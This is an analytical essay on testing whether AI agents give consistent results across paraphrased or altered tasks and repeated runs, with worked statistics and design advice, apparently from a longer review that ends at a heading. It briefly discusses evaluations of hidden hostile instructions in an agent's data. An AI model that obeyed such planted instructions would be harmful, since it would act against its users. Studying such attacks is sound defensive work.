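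The Princeton study uses the same two distances for repeated runs. Raj and colleagues add weights that make later differences count more. They argue that an agent often explores at the start of a task, but that variation near the end is a sign of unreliable execution. In a simplified version of their linear weights, a difference at step t has weight t, so the weights for five steps add up to 15. Replacing the first action gives a similarity of 1 − 1/15 = 0.93, and replacing the last gives 1 − 5/15 = 0.67. Without weights, both would score 0.80.

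### Results agreed more often than the order of actions

When the researchers changed only the instructions, output consistency was mostly between 0.75 and 0.90. These values are hard to interpret without a comparison, because random variation between runs could alone produce scores in this range. For a task with a 90% success rate, two runs with identical instructions agree only 82% of the time.

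Changes to the surroundings lowered the scores more. With the issue text in a tracker, Kimi-K2 had a success rate of 25.3% on SWE-bench Verified and an output consistency of 0.605. With XML output on BFCL, it succeeded in only 0.1% of runs, with an output consistency of 0.345. The trajectory scores were as follows:

| | Action mix | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, issue in tracker | 0.931 | 0.549 |
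| GPT-5-mini, issue in tracker | 0.970 | 0.584 |
| Kimi-K2, XML output | 0.601 | 0.571 |
| Kimi-K2, Spider2-DBT | 0.83–0.86 | about 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini, Spider2-DBT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.64–0.65 |

Raj and colleagues conclude that, with the issue in a tracker, both agents chose similar tools but struggled to put them in a stable order. For GPT-5-mini, the recorded actions can't support this conclusion. On Spider2-DBT, its runs in Codex consist almost entirely of one action, "run a command", and its mix score of 0.970 suggests the same is true of SWE-bench Verified. If every action has the same name, the mix is always identical and there is no order to vary. The order score then depends only on length. For example, comparing a run of 23 commands with a run of 40 gives a score of 23/40 = 0.58, whatever the commands do.

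The weights have the same problem. They raised GPT-5-mini's order score with the tracker from 0.584 to 0.736, and the researchers interpret this rise as variation early in the work. But when all the actions look alike, the algorithm can place the extra ones anywhere in the list, and it puts them at the start because edits count least there. In one analysis of Spider2-DBT, 70.1% of the edits for GPT-5-mini fell in the first fifth of the run. The researchers acknowledge this in the paper's appendix and warn against drawing conclusions about timing for agents with so few types of action.

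Kimi-K2's runs are easier to interpret because OpenHands records several kinds of action, such as editing a file, running a command and planning. With the column headings in Spider2-DBT reordered, weighting late differences more heavily lowered Kimi-K2's order score from 0.431 to 0.377. Its runs began with the same exploration and diverged when the agent first had to use the column names in its code.

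The paper claims that trajectory scores are far more sensitive than success rates. The two most striking failures it reports don't support this, because success rates of 25.3% and 0.1% already reveal a serious problem. The researchers had to read the records of individual runs to find the causes.

The tracker result's success rate of 25.3% also has an unusually large stated error of ±16.5 percentage points, whereas sampling 500 independent tasks would give a standard error of about 2 points. The three trials may have had very different success rates, as they would if the simulated tracker had failed during some of them. A tester would need to rule out such a fault before attributing the loss to the agent.

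### A consistency of 0.345 when nearly every run fails

Kimi-K2's output consistency with XML is lower than the published formula allows. If the original run succeeds and all three XML runs fail, the XML runs agree with one another, so three of the six pairs agree and U is 0.5. If the original run fails too, U is 1. Almost every XML run failed, so the average over tasks can't be much below 0.5. Including all three original runs instead of one lowers the minimum only to 6/15 = 0.4.

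A score of 0.345 would make sense if the researchers compared each XML run only with runs of the original. When every XML run fails, a pair agrees only if the original run also failed. The score is then the failure rate on the original tasks, which implies that Kimi-K2 completed about 65% of them in JSON. If the tracker's score of 0.605 was calculated the same way, 39.5% of those comparisons disagreed, and the success rate with the original issue text was at most 25.3 + 39.5 = 64.8%.

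This calculation favors weak agents. An agent that completed only 10% of the original tasks and none of the reworded ones would have an output consistency of 0.90.

### Why perfect consistency is the wrong null hypothesis

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and asks how surprising the data would be if it were true. For results, Raj and colleagues take perfect consistency as the null hypothesis: every pair of results agrees. With M tasks, they calculate

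T = √M × (average U − 1) / (standard deviation of U between tasks)

They treat T as following a standard normal distribution, so a value below −1.645 is significant at the 5% level. Stars in the paper's charts mark significant scores.

If the agent is perfectly consistent, however, U is 1 for every task, so the standard deviation is 0 and T is 0/0, which is undefined. T has no bell curve because the null hypothesis allows no random variation. A single disagreement is therefore enough to refute the hypothesis without a statistical test.

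The formula doesn't give a star for that refutation, because a disagreement on one task out of 500 makes T only −1. If r tasks disagree by the same amount, T is about −√r, so two tasks give −1.4 and three give −1.7. A star therefore means little more than some disagreement on at least three tasks. An agent would get a star whether its results were identical on 497 of 500 tasks or its success rate fell to zero.

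Variation between runs makes the null hypothesis of perfect consistency even less useful, because a tester could reject it without rewording the task. The hypothesis also weakens the paper's advice on dividing a budget. The paper favours more variants per task over more tasks, but it derives this from a variance formula that equals zero under the null hypothesis.

### Comparing reworded runs with repeated runs

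The trajectory test has a better null hypothesis, which is that the original task and its reworded variants produce trajectories with the same distribution. An agent's runs can vary widely and still satisfy this hypothesis, as long as rewording the task doesn't make them systematically different.

The test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two groups:

MMD² = average similarity within the original runs + average similarity within the variant runs − 2 × average similarity between the groups

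Here are two invented agents whose reworded runs are equally unlike their original runs:

| | Within original runs | Within variant runs | Between groups | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Wording-sensitive agent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The erratic agent's runs differ just as much when the wording stays the same. The wording-sensitive agent follows nearly the same sequence of actions each time it sees a given wording, but a different sequence when the wording changes. Kimi-K2's order score of 0.549 with the tracker could come from either pattern. The main results don't show which one it is, because they report the two distances and their stars rather than MMD values.

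The similarity in this formula must be positive definite, a mathematical condition that ensures the true MMD² is never negative. A similarity based directly on Levenshtein distance may not meet this condition. Raj and colleagues therefore use a "global alignment kernel", which adds up contributions from all the ways to line up two lists instead of using only the one that needs the fewest edits.

MMD also works for results. Let p be the probability of success with the original wording of a task and q the probability with the variant, and let the similarity be 1 when two results match and 0 when they don't. The formula then simplifies to

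MMD² = 2(p − q)²

The difference is squared for each task before averaging, so gains on some tasks can't cancel losses on others. For the invented agent B, which has the same chance of success under every wording, MMD² is 0. For agent C, it is 2 on every task where one wording always works and the other always fails. MMD² is therefore better suited to measuring variant consistency than the published output measure or a ratio of average success rates.

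Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a practical way to judge whether such a difference is larger than chance. They developed it for written answers, but it also applies to agents:

1. Run the original and the variant k times each.
2. Calculate the similarities within the original runs and between the two groups, and measure how far these two sets of similarities differ.
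3. Pool all 2k runs, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
4. Count how often a random division gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

If rewording has no effect, the labels "original" and "variant" are arbitrary, so the real division should look like the random ones. The random divisions need no new runs, which matters because runs are the main expense.

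With three trials per version, however, this kind of test can't establish an effect on a single task. Suppose all three original runs succeed and all three variant runs fail. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two labelled groups of three. The real division and the same division with the labels swapped both give the largest possible MMD, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With five runs of each version, it would be 2/252, or 0.8%. Testers with fewer runs can still combine evidence from many tasks, as Raj and colleagues do when they average MMD² over a benchmark.

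Very large samples create the opposite problem. Almost any rewording changes the probabilities slightly, and with enough runs a test will detect the change. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) illustrate this in *Testing for LLM response differences*. They asked the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". Of the 168,700 answers to each question, 87.0% were yes without the dots and 94.8% with them. One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man" in the second question, so the dots may not be the only cause of the difference, but the general point still holds.

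Acharyya and colleagues therefore replace the single original wording with a collection of wordings that the tester regards as equivalent. Under their test, a new wording counts as different only if its success rate is far from the rates of all the wordings in the collection. This is useful for deciding whether one new wording is exceptional, but less useful for measuring how sensitive an agent is to wording, because a collection with widely varying success rates makes almost any new rate look normal. Agent runs are too expensive for samples of this size to be realistic, so missing a real effect is the greater risk. Reporting the size of the effect as well as its significance helps in both situations.

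### Repeated paraphrasing and unused code

Raj and colleagues also tested whether stronger changes do more harm, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They paraphrased each issue 3, 6 or 10 times in succession, and did the same with back-translation. In another test, they added 10, 30 or 75 unused functions to each of the software's source files, except the files that the correct fix changes.

Success rates fell gradually as the chains of paraphrases and translations got longer, but there was no such trend as the amount of unused code grew. Both the success rate and output consistency were higher with 30 unused functions per file than with 10, then fell back to about the earlier level with 75. The researchers suggest that the agent ignores code that is clearly unused. It may also have seen little of this code, because the files it had to edit contained none. With 50 tasks, the standard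 error of a success rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so small changes are uninformative.

The researchers ran each original task 12 times and compared the variants with the majority result. This removes most of the noise from the originals but none from the variants. If an agent has an 80% chance of success under every wording, the majority result is almost always a success, and a reworded run matches it only about 80% of the time. The consistency score would then be about 0.8 even though wording has no effect.

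The 12 repeated runs could have corrected for this. Comparing each run with the majority of the other 11 would show how often a run matches the majority when the task's wording is unchanged. Only agreement below that level would be evidence that the rewording changed the agent's behavior.

### Variants that changed the task

In every example in the paper's appendix, the agent completed the original task but failed the variant. Some of these failures are reasonable responses to a different task.

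One BFCL request is for the colour codes of navy, purple and maroon. Back-translation changed maroon to burgundy, which is a different colour. An agent that looks up burgundy has followed the instructions, but its call doesn't match a call for maroon.

Typing errors damaged a SWE-bench task in a similar way. The issue describes how a function in the web framework Django should handle certain special characters and gives the exact expected output. The errors removed one of those characters from that output, so the variant specifies the wrong behaviour. A misspelled word in a refund request is easy to understand, but a character missing from a specification may be the one the task is about.

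Added time limits also change a task. Some insertions in the SWE-bench tests gave the agent a deadline or told it to follow standard coding practices. An agent with a deadline might sensibly do less testing. GPT-5-mini's runs with insertions were noticeably shorter than its other runs, but not every insertion set a deadline. One published example only adds "How are you doing today?" before the issue.

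Raj and colleagues defend moving the issue text to a tracker as realistic, since companies keep issues in trackers. This fairly tests whether an agent can work with a tracker, but when the agent fails to retrieve the text, the test doesn't measure how sensitive it is to the wording.

Requiring XML output instead of JSON changes the correct end state. The agent must still choose the same function and arguments, but only an XML file passes, so the test measures an additional skill.

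The cause of Kimi-K2's collapse is also uncertain. The paper attributes it to malformed XML, such as mismatched tags and missing brackets, and suggests that developers trained the model mainly to write JSON. But the run in the appendix failed for another reason. The task was to write a function call for the area of a triangle. In the JSON version, the agent wrote its answer with a one-line command. In the XML version, it tried to use OpenHands' file editor but left out a required setting, "security_risk". The error message named the missing setting, but the agent repeated the mistake more than 15 times until it reached the 300-second limit.

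In that run, the agent made a faulty call to the editor and never submitted XML for checking. If many runs failed this way, the 0.1% success rate reflects a weakness in how Kimi-K2 works with this scaffold. That would matter to anyone using the two together, but a different scaffold or a simpler way to save the file might remove most of the weakness.

### Could memorised issues favour the original wording?

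The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so a model may have seen both the issue and its fix during training. If the original wording helps the model remember the fix, paraphrasing the issue would lower performance even if the model understands both versions equally well. The drop would then look like a weakness in understanding.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by changing the issue and the software separately. They reworded the issue, and a second model and a human engineer checked the meaning. In the software, they renamed files, classes and functions throughout the project. They also reordered definitions and rewrote code near the fault without changing what it did. The table gives success rates averaged over three versions of each task.

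| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue lowered success rates by at most 2 percentage points, while changing the names in the software lowered them by 6 to 7. If memory contributes to these success rates, it seems to depend much more on those names than on the exact wording of the issue. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain a large loss from paraphrasing alone.

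New names could also make the work harder for an agent with no memory of the project. For example, Chen and colleagues' system might change "QuerySet", which suggests a set of database queries, to "LedgerSuite", which does not. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks (19) both with and without the changes. This is only weak evidence of memorisation, because the model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks. Chance could hide a loss that small.

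Memory can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave models a task's identification number and a few fragments of the issue, without access to the software. Each model recalled specific details of more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. The paraphrases that Raj and colleagues print still contain the project's name and the identification number. An agent that recognises the task from these can recall the fix however the task is worded, so its results will agree.

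*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a manual analysis of 251 fixes by an earlier agent on SWE-bench, in which the issue text included the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. A paraphrase that drops or garbles that code removes information the agent could use to solve the task, as well as familiar wording.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a revised coding benchmark that prevents agents from looking up fixes during a test, but acknowledges that this can't undo memorisation that happened during training. Raj and colleagues describe a test that renames variables and functions, which would have helped to separate memorisation from sensitivity to wording, but their main results don't include it.

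### When a different route matters

Low trajectory consistency is not a fault in itself. In variant 1 of the refund example above, the agent checks the fare rules before it looks up the booking, which is harmless if it can read the rules without the booking. In variant 2, the agent cancels the booking without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the airline's policy. Comparing trajectories can reveal this violation, which an end-state check would miss.

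But by the order score, the violation is the smaller difference, with a similarity of 0.80 against 0.60. Giving late steps more weight doesn't reliably fix this, because a required step can come at any point in a run. The action mix ranks the two correctly here, but only because the agent left out a type of action entirely. If the agent had asked for confirmation after cancelling, the mix would be identical to the original. An airline that cares about confirmation would do better to check directly that "confirm" comes before "cancel" in every run.

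The recorded actions can also be too coarse. In one example, the agent called the same function twice with the same list of personality traits, but set an optional scale to "medium" in only one of the calls. The trajectory scores treat the two calls as identical because they compare only function names. The difference may be harmless if "medium" is the default, but the scores would also treat refunds of €50 and €500 as identical.

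Raj and colleagues recognise that many tasks have several valid solutions. They propose grouping similar trajectories into strategies and measuring consistency within each group, so that an agent isn't penalised for having two good methods. This requires enough runs to identify the groups, and three trials per prompt are too few. Grouping also doesn't establish that a strategy is valid, since runs that skip confirmation could form their own group. If one wording always leads to one strategy and another wording always leads to a second, consistency within each group is perfect even though the wording determines the strategy.

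An agent can take a different route to a correct result but need many more actions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) expects agents with consistent trajectories to have consistent costs as well. Chen and colleagues describe a Django task that an agent completed in 37 actions with the original names and 217 with new ones, submitting the same fix both times. Turning one list of actions into the other takes at least 180 edits, so the order score can't be above 37/217 = 0.17, while output consistency for the pair is a perfect 1. The longer run was 33 actions short of the 250-action limit, which would have ended the attempt.

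## What the tests share, where they differ and what a sound design needs

In every test below, researchers either repeated a task or changed something that should not affect the correct result, then checked whether the agent still reached that result. The tests differ in almost every other way.

| Test | What changes | How the variants were made and checked | What counts as the same result | Runs of each variant | Main scores |
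|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | The simulated customer's wording | A language model improvises; no check of each message | Correct final database and required facts | One per phrasing, several per task | pass^k |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Request wording; tool faults and formats in separate tests | GPT-4o; no check of meaning described | Correct final database or short answer | Originals repeated; no repeats of a rewording described | Outcome consistency, ratio of success rates |
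| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Desktop appearance; detail in the instructions | By the researchers; by GPT-5 with minor human corrections | Scoring program accepts the result | One per desktop, three per instruction | pass^3, tasks gained and lost |
| ReliabilityBench | Request wording, distractors and tool faults | A language model wrote the paraphrases; no check described | Correct final state | Two | Success rate at each strength |
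| De Zarzà and colleagues | Wording and framing of science problems | A language model, then a check by hand | Text about as similar to a reference solution | One | Stability rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Requests, tool text, available tools, errors | Language models and fixed rules; GPT-5.4 rated a sample | Correct tool call | One | Average success rate |
| Raj and colleagues | Instructions and surroundings | Paraphrase, back-translation, typing errors and others; some examples changed the task | Both runs succeed or both fail; similar actions | Three | Average agreement, similarity of actions |

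The tests with the most dependable scoring tend to have the weakest checks on their variants. τ-bench, ReliabilityBench and the Princeton airline tasks all use the final database to score a run, but their papers describe no check that each new wording keeps the original meaning. De Zarzà and colleagues checked their variants by hand, then scored the answers with a similarity measure that can miss a wrong number. Low scores may therefore come from a changed task in ReliabilityBench, or from the scoring method in the similarity test, rather than from inconsistent behavior.

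Few researchers run each rewording more than once. Gupta (in ReliabilityBench) and Raj and colleagues did, but both averaged the runs in a way that doesn't separate the effect of wording from chance. Most of the tests also report one average per condition rather than results for each task.

None of the seven tests combines variants checked for equivalent meaning, repeated runs of every variant, end-state scoring and published results for each task. Researchers have already used each of these methods, so a sound test mostly needs to combine them.

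### Tasks with a trustworthy answer key

A tester should start with tasks whose answer key a person has confirmed, since almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks were faulty.

One check is to score an agent that does nothing. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, looked for tasks that count as complete even when the agent takes no action. For example, if a customer asks for a refund that the airline's policy forbids, the correct final database is the unchanged one. An agent that misunderstands every wording and does nothing would pass this task every time and so look consistent. The tester can keep such tasks but should report them separately, or also score what the agent tells the customer.

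The other check is to give the agent the wrong request. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, did this with models that control a simulated robot arm from a camera image and a written instruction. They placed the robot in one task's scene and gave it another task's instruction. On all four sets of tasks, nearly all of the model OpenVLA's success depended on having the right instruction. For two stronger models, paraphrases lowered success on only one set, which was also the set where all of their success depended on the instruction. In the other sets, much of what the robot had to do was clear from the scene.

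A robot that ignored its instructions would look perfectly consistent across wordings in some scenes. The same could happen with an airline agent asked for a refund if the customer's account contained only one booking and cancelling it were the obvious thing to do. To rule this out, the tester can replace the refund request with a request for a different seat and check that the agent no longer cancels the booking.

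### Variants that match real use

An airline can sample wordings from its customers' messages, but designers of public benchmarks usually have a language model write the variants.

The choice of model for rewording tasks matters. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models tend to silently correct typing errors or refuse to add them, so they used GPT-4o mini for the typing errors and a newer model for the paraphrases. It also helps to separate typing errors, paraphrases and shortened messages, since typing errors did more harm than paraphrases in several of the tests above.

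In the robot study, Li and colleagues generated many candidate paraphrases, filtered them, and picked the ones that were furthest apart by an embedding measure. This tests a broad range of phrasings with a small number of wordings, but it favours unusual ones, so the average doesn't estimate how often real customers would see a failure. A random sample of real messages estimates that rate better but may miss a rare wording that always fails.

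### Checking that a variant is still the same task

Before anyone runs an agent, the tester can write down what defines the task and compare each variant with the list. Shahriyar and colleagues turned this into a program for tests in which someone hides hostile instructions in an agent's data, but the method also suits ordinary rewording. Their definition has three parts:

same task ⇔ same facts, same relations between them and same accepted outcome

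For the refund request, the facts are the booking number and the fare. The relation is that the refund goes to the card used to pay for this booking. The accepted outcome is a cancelled booking, one refund and no other change. Shahriyar and colleagues also require that the variant be well formed, change only what the test is meant to change, and leave the agent able to complete the task.

Here are some invented wordings with the result of such a check:

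| Wording | Result |
|---|---|
| "Call off booking 4471 and put the fare back on the card I paid with." | Same task |
| "Cancel booking 4471 and give me my money back." | Reject: no longer names the card |
| "Cancel 4471, or was it 4417? Refund the card I paid with." | Reject: adds a doubt that calls for a question |
| "My fare is refundable, so cancel booking 4471 and refund the card I paid with." | Reject: adds a hint about the fare rules |

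Hints, like the one in the Princeton paraphrase that told the agent the Eiffel Tower is in France, need as much care as omissions.

A reviewer who compares a variant with the original request may fill in what the variant leaves out. A second reviewer should therefore read each variant with the policy and the database, but without the original request, and write down the final state that the customer is asking for. The variant is unsuitable if that state differs from the answer key, or if the reviewer would have to ask the customer a question first.

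The reviewers shouldn't know which variants the agents failed. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in those variants and throw out wordings that were difficult but fair, which would make the agents look more consistent than they are.

Variants that change the agent's surroundings need a different check. Shahriyar and colleagues show that replaying a saved list of correct actions can give the wrong answer about whether a task still works. In 32 of 96 small test cases, the saved actions failed even though another approved route still led to the right result. For instance, if the tool "cancel_booking" becomes "void_reservation", the saved actions call a tool that no longer exists, but the task is still possible. In 16 other cases, the saved actions succeeded although the accepted outcome had changed.

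### How often machine paraphrases change the task

The estimates vary widely, partly because researchers used different kinds of text and different judges.

The highest figure comes from the robot study. A language model judge and an embedding filter had already approved the paraphrases, but one author read 240 of them and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. That figure rests on the judgement of one person, who knew the study's hypotheses. Rewording can also easily change the meaning of instructions for robots. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study of models that score robot behaviour, lists substitutions that its filter rejects. These include swaps between "place the apple" and "drop the apple", which are different tasks, and between "the orange block" and "the amber block", which may be different blocks.

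Paraphrases of mathematics problems and factual questions kept their meaning more reliably. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people checked about 1,250 pairs that had passed an automatic filter and agreed with the filter on more than 92% of the pairs in every dataset.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for instructions that tell a language model how to grade answers. Human annotators had reviewed the paraphrases, which had an average embedding similarity of 0.93. But when three people rated whether each pair of instructions required the same task, the average rating was only 76 out of 100. The paper calls this highly equivalent, but a rating of 76 leaves room for some real differences between the tasks.

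GPT-5.4 detected no change in intent in the pairs that Zhou and colleagues audited, but a language model may miss the same changes in meaning as the model that wrote the paraphrase.

These figures don't cover the long customer-service or coding requests that many agents receive, so a tester has to measure how often paraphrases of those requests change the task. Even a low rate matters when each task has several paraphrases. If 8% of paraphrases change the task, independently of one another, the chance that a set of five contains at least one bad paraphrase is 1 − 0.92⁵ = 34%. If 32% do, the chance is about 85%.

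Automatic filters can reduce the work of checking paraphrases but can't replace reading them. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a second model that accepts a paraphrase only if it keeps the same intent and constraints and neither adds nor removes a requirement. *Same Question, Different Answers* also tests a stricter rule that requires two different models to accept the paraphrase.

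Embedding filters are much weaker. Shahriyar and colleagues set the threshold for each of four embedding models so that it accepted 95% of harmless edits. At those thresholds, the filters also accepted 75–100% of edits that deliberately changed the task, for example by naming a different person to pay. Swapping one name moves an embedding less than adding a harmless sentence does. With one such filter, the model Mistral seemed open to attack on all 64 tasks, but on 38 of them every successful "attack" had changed the task itself.

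But bad paraphrases don't always explain a loss. When the robot researchers kept only the pairs their reviewer judged equivalent, every estimated loss from a single paraphrase stayed within its original margin of error. Reporting results with and without the doubtful variants lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on them.

### Several wordings, several runs of each

Once the variants have passed these checks, the tester runs every wording of every task several times. Suppose two invented agents attempt one task in five wordings, with four runs of each wording:

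| Successes out of 4 | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| Agent E | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 80% |

Agent D fails only with wording 4, and it fails every time. Agent E's failures are spread over four wordings. To measure the difference, the tester estimates the wording term in the variance formula for the three agents A, B and C. With p̂ as the observed success rate for one wording and K as the number of runs per wording, the estimate is

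variance of p̂ between wordings − average of p̂(1 − p̂) / (K − 1)

The subtraction is necessary because averages of four runs differ by chance even if the wording has no effect. The second term estimates this chance variation. It divides by K − 1 rather than K because p̂(1 − p̂) is too small on average when it comes from only a few runs.

| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates by wording | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.75 |
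| Variance between wordings | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| Expected from chance | 0 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.20 | −0.0375, or about −0.04 |

(The variance of the five rates is the sum of their squared distances from 0.8, divided by 4.)

The square root of 0.20 is about 0.45, so agent D's chance of success varies between wordings with a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points. Agent E's estimate is negative because its success rates are closer together than chance would usually make them. A true variance can't be negative, so the tester reads the estimate as zero.

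Each wording needs at least two runs, because with only one, K − 1 in the formula is zero and the tester can't estimate the noise.

A test should run all the wordings in random order, because otherwise a temporary problem such as an overloaded server might affect only some of the paraphrases. A useful control is to include the original wording twice, as if it were two variants. This happened by accident in the robot study, when a software fault ran the baseline a second time. It scored 85.6% on the first run and 83.6% on the second, so a two-point difference between wordings would have meant little in that experiment.

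### Why one task is not enough

Agent D's pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If its four failures had fallen at random among the 20 runs, all four would have landed on the same wording only about 0.1% of the time. But the result covers only one wording of one request. Agent D might handle every other task well in any wording, or wording 4 might contain a mistake that both reviewers missed.

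Estimates for a single task are imprecise. If an agent has an 80% chance of success in every run, whatever the wording, the true variance in its success rate between wordings is zero, but estimates from five wordings with four runs each have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Averaging over 50 tasks reduces this to about 0.0045. The tester has to keep negative estimates until after averaging, because setting them to zero first would raise this agent's average to about 0.01.

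Testing an agent on 50 tasks, with five wordings per task and four runs per wording, takes 1,000 runs. Thinkingbox-Bench used about ten times as many for each model, with 20 runs of a single opening request for each of 507 tasks. A benchmark that already runs each task 20 times could divide those runs among five wordings, and the only extra work would be writing and checking the variants.

The same 1,000 runs could also cover 100 tasks with two runs per wording. For the agent above, the standard error would rise from 0.0045 to about 0.008, but the result would depend less on which tasks the tester chose. This design is better if a few tasks are likely to be very sensitive to wording and most are not.

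**Margins of error should come from resampling whole tasks.** As with ReliabilityBench's 160 episodes, treating the 1,000 runs as independent would make the result look too certain. Shahriyar and colleagues avoid this with a method called the bootstrap. For 50 tasks it works as follows:

1. Draw 50 tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
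2. Keep all 20 runs of each drawn task together and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

In the robot study, the strength of the evidence for a gain depended on what was resampled. In one experiment with ten tasks and 250 attempts, the robot followed whichever of three paraphrases its model was most confident in at each step. Success rose by 10 percentage points compared with a single fixed paraphrase. Resampling only individual attempts gave an interval from 3.2 to 16.8 points, which suggests a real gain. Resampling tasks as well widened the interval to between −1.6 and 22.0 points, so there may have been no gain.

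To compare two agents, the tester gives both the same tasks and wordings, calculates the difference between them on each task, and resamples those differences. As with the paired tests in the study of desktop tasks, this helps because hard tasks affect both agents alike.

### Scoring by end state and publishing every task

All wordings of a task should share one end-state check, because separate checks could introduce differences of their own. The check should cover the whole database, so that an extra booking counts as a failure. Rules about how the agent carries out the task, such as asking for confirmation before cancelling, need their own check in every run. The tester should count technical faults separately and repeat the affected runs.

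The published results should include the number of successes for every task and wording, as in the table for agents D and E. A grid of 50 tasks and five wordings has only 250 numbers. With these counts, readers can calculate any of the scores in this field, resample the tasks and look up the wordings that failed, which readers of ReliabilityBench can't do.

### Average, worst wording or all wordings

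Most readers will want a single number as well as the grid. Three candidates give very different pictures of agents D and E:

| Score for one task | Agent D | Agent E | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over the wordings | 80% | 80% | How many failed requests to plan for |
| Success rate with the worst wording | 0% | 75% | Which wordings or customers need help |
| Chance that one run of every wording succeeds | 0% | 0.75⁴ × 1 = 32% | Which tasks to leave to the agent without review |

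An airline that wants to know how many staff it needs to correct mistakes can use the average, provided each wording appears in the test about as often as in real messages.

The worst-wording score matters when some users always use the same wording. If wording 4 is the German version of the request, agent D fails every customer who writes in German, and the 80% average doesn't show it. The score also helps developers find faults, because it distinguishes agent D, which needs one specific repair, from agent E, which needs to become more dependable in general.

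The all-wordings score is the strictest, and it extends pass^k from repeated runs of the same phrasing to runs of different phrasings. A task passes only if the agent succeeds on every phrasing in the set, so the score suits decisions about which tasks an agent may carry out unattended.

The two stricter scores have drawbacks that the average doesn't share. Picking the lowest of several noisy success rates makes an agent look less consistent than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 80% under all five wordings would average a worst-wording score of only 56% with four runs per wording. Both scores also tend to fall as the tester adds wordings, so they are comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings and runs. A single bad paraphrase that changes the task can reduce either score for that task to zero.

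Shahriyar and colleagues calculate a worst-case score by taking the lowest result among all valid versions of each task and averaging these results across tasks. They ran each version once, so a task's lowest result is 1 only if every version succeeded, and the worst-case score is therefore the same as the all-wordings score. Each task has 24 valid versions, so an agent with a 95% chance of success on every run would pass all of them only 29% of the time, even if the differences between versions had no effect on it.

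None of the three scores separates the effect of wording from chance, so the wording variance should be reported beside them. Rewriting customers' requests into a standard form may help if that variance is high, but if it is near zero and the success rate is still too low, the developer has to look for another cause.

### Minimum scores for deployment

Several authors propose that companies require minimum scores before deploying an agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and predictability before a customer-service agent moves from an isolated trial to real customers. They also argue that the requirements should be stricter for agents that act more independently. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

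The most detailed proposal is for banks and insurers. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft from September 2026 linked to the non-profit organisation MLCommons, describe a standard record for each agent in use. The record states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. The company then tests whether the agent stays within those limits. Several of the proposed rules bear on consistency:

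- The company sets the minimum scores, called "floors", before it runs the tests, so it can't adjust them to fit the results.
- If the agent fails a safety floor, the company can't issue the record, however good the agent's average performance is.
- Each measure stays separate, with no overall score. The list of measures includes success across repeated runs and consistency across equivalent inputs.
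- The record expires. In both of the draft's examples it lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, the tools or the controls.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* would likewise require new tests of the affected parts after any change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow.

Separate floors are a sensible fix for the Princeton study's overall score, in which better-calibrated confidence could hide a lack of progress on consistency. But the proposals don't yet give a company a number to use. The example floors from Hsu and colleagues are conditions such as never attempting a prohibited filing, along with an unspecified threshold for noticing when a request lies outside the agent's field. Neither example has a floor for consistency across wordings, and the draft leaves open how many repeated runs are needed.

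A usable floor must specify the score, the source of the wordings, and the number of wordings and runs. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance that the agent passes a task in all wordings. An agent with a 98% chance of success on every run would pass five wordings, run once each, about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If the bank ran each wording four times and required all 20 runs to succeed, the same agent would pass only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

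The floor also needs a confidence level. If the bank tests 50 randomly chosen tasks and 45 pass, the observed score is 90%, but the true score could easily be several points lower. For 95% confidence that the true score is above 90%, the agent would have to pass at least 49 of the 50. To show only that an agent succeeds in at least 95% of runs, at the same confidence level, the bank would need 59 independent runs without a failure. Runs of the same few tasks aren't independent, so in practice it would need more.

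### Training to the paraphrases

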